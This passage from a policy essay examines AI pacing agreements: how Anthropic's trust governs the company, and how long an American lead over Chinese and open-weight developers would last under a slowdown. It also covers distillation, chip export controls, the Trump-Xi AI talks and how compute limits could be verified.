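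The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. In October one of the trust's four seats on the board was empty, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, would break a tie. According to 凤凰网, the company's nominating committee can also refuse the trust's choice for one seat and put the matter to an employee vote. The agreement that governs the trust was not public, so loops could only presume that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque.

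Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put more pressure on this structure. So far the new shareholders have not changed it. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced the delay in training the next model. An ordinary company might have feared to do this so soon after taking investors' money. But he and the other founders wanted the delay, and nobody yet knows whether the trust could impose one they opposed.

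## Developers outside the agreement

Anthropic's six-week delay gave every other developer time to gain on it. A similar objection applies to agreements, laws and public ownership, because the developers they leave out need not slow down. The most important outsiders are Chinese companies, which American law cannot bind, and makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If the careful developers slow down, less careful ones may take the lead.

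### How much time a lead buys

Amodei accepts a version of this objection. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian countries, above all China. If they slow down more, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and endanger national security.

Suppose the leaders are L months ahead, meaning that a follower would need L months to reach their present capability. If the follower keeps its pace and the leaders slow to a fraction r of that pace, the gap shrinks by 1 − r months every month and closes after L/(1 − r) months. Leaders who are six months ahead and slow to half the follower's pace therefore lose their lead after 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 months.

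| Leaders' speed | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Nine-tenths speed | 30 months | 60 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time. In 12 months at half speed, the leaders make progress that would otherwise have taken six months, so safety researchers gain six months. At three-quarters speed, the leaders take 24 months to make 18 months' worth of progress, so researchers again gain six months. The time gained always equals the original lead. Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two, so on these assumptions American companies would need to be that far ahead.

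### When followers learn from the leaders

The formula assumes that followers would progress just as fast if the leaders stood still. That is doubtful, because followers learn a lot from the leaders' products. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation and says they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Decoder reports. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to another report in The Decoder. Both accusers have a stake in the matter, but distillation is cheap and effective enough that some developers very likely use it.

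Suppose a share k of the followers' progress comes from the leaders and slows down when they do. If the leaders slow to a fraction r of full speed, the followers advance at a rate of (1 − k) + kr. The gap shrinks by (1 − k)(1 − r) months every month, so a lead of L months lasts L/((1 − k)(1 − r)) months. If k is one half, a six-month lead at half speed lasts 24 months instead of 12, and safety researchers gain a year instead of six months. If followers learned everything from the leaders, the lead would never disappear. The value of k is unknown, and it probably falls as followers get closer, because they have less left to copy.

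The two sides may also differ in how fast they can advance. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. At half speed, it would then still advance at 95% of the Chinese rate, and a six-month lead would last ten years. Parrack adds that pacing may slow developers less than it seems to, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

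This estimate does not fit the recent past very well. If American laboratories had been advancing nearly twice as fast, their lead would have grown by almost a month every month, and it has not. Copying could explain this, because it lets a slower follower keep up. It may also be that extra computing power speeds up research much more once AI does a lot of the research, which has begun only recently. If so, Parrack's estimate may fit the next few years better than the last few.

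### How large the lead is

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago the leader performed as well as the follower does now. Epoch AI, a research organization, does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests, two of them unavailable to developers. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models' hacking abilities, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first reached each open model's score.

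| Source | Follower | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | About 3 |
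| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | About 6 |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results implied that its model was only about two months behind. The longer estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and DeepSeek could not have prepared for the private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek's model on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, found a similar pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

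The gap also depends on the skill. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The hacking result is more relevant to an agreement about dangerous AI.

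Some popular figures can't be used in the formula. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap in scores between the best American and Chinese models, but closing it might take a week or a year.

All these estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have internal models far stronger than their public ones, so the true lead may be longer. The estimates also measure past gaps, while the formula depends on how long followers will take to catch up. If the Americans are three to eight months ahead and followers do not depend on them, pacing would gain three to eight months.

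Open-weight models would matter even if they never took the lead, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well in hacking tests on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. The world therefore had about five months to prepare before this level of hacking ability became freely available.

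Congress could at least bind American makers of open models, such as Amazon. But the US government considered a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban also would not have affected the best open-weight models, because they are Chinese.

### Chips and stolen models

The United States restricts exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can run fewer experiments and train smaller models. If this cut their progress to 70% of its present rate, American developers could slow to 70% as well and keep their whole lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. TIME agrees that a shortage of chips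 is holding China back, but notes that China has abundant energy, so it could make good use of any extra chips it bought or made.

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories get around chip controls by smuggling chips and using foreign data centers. In a paper about the competition in 2028, it asks for tighter controls and measures against distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic projects an American lead of 12 to 24 months if such measures are adopted. Amodei hopes to gain about the same amount of time by pacing. The projection comes from a company that competes with the Chinese laboratories and would profit from the measures.

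Export controls do little good if someone steals the model. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole lead at once, and stolen research methods can be nearly as valuable. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason and thinks companies are not on track to protect their models from a foreign state. Pacing could give companies time to improve their security, which was part of the purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay.

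Critics object that trying to preserve a lead intensifies the race. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals "hostile" and "groundless". The Decoder described an earlier essay by Amodei as Cold War logic.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also suggests that if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, China might take greater risks to catch up, or decide that American talk of safety was a trick.

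Both sides have a point if a leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Export controls that doubled the lead would double the leader's safety level, but if they also doubled the enmity, the safety level would stay the same. The controls could still be useful in negotiations, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections.

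### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing. They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

| Meeting | Reported agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Published by the White House |
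| September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November | Published by the White House |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |
| November | People must always be involved in military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US treasury secretary |

The September commitments are firmer, although the written record of them is American. The White House published the results of the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes the incident channel, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the deadline for the dialogue. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*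 (2026), though Xi said AI must develop under human control.

The November agreements rest mostly on what officials said. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, Catherine Thorbecke noted in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the military agreement to CNBC the day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

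None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Still, a channel for incidents is a reasonable place to start. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

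### Checking a limit across borders

That treaty was comparatively easy to verify because satellites could count missile silos. They can also find large data centers, which need a lot of power and cooling. But a data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors would therefore need to know where the advanced chips are and how they are being used. They could track new chips from the few factories that make them, although chips already sold or smuggled would be harder to find. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking how a developer uses its chips by having the chips regularly save a record of the model in training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to see whether the developer had described it honestly. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of the training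 consists of the model producing answers, just as it does for customers.

The inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. Suppose both countries agree to go at half speed, but the one that is three months behind secretly goes at full speed. It gains half a month of progress on the other every month and catches up in six months, so the inspectors would have to discover the violation well before then.

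Nobody has shown that such a system would work between hostile governments. Anthropic would not let even METR publish much of its evidence, and an American company would be far more wary of Chinese inspectors, as a Chinese company would be of American ones. It is also unclear whether China wants a limit. When the American executives endorsed pacing in September, Berkowitz observed that no one in China was having a similar change of heart.

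Verification might not have to be perfect, however. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research only 1.9 times as fast. If that relationship also holds for small projects, a secret project with a twentieth of a leading laboratory's chips would advance at a little over a fifth of the laboratory's full speed. The project would keep falling behind even if the laboratory slowed to half speed, unless it could steal the laboratory's models.
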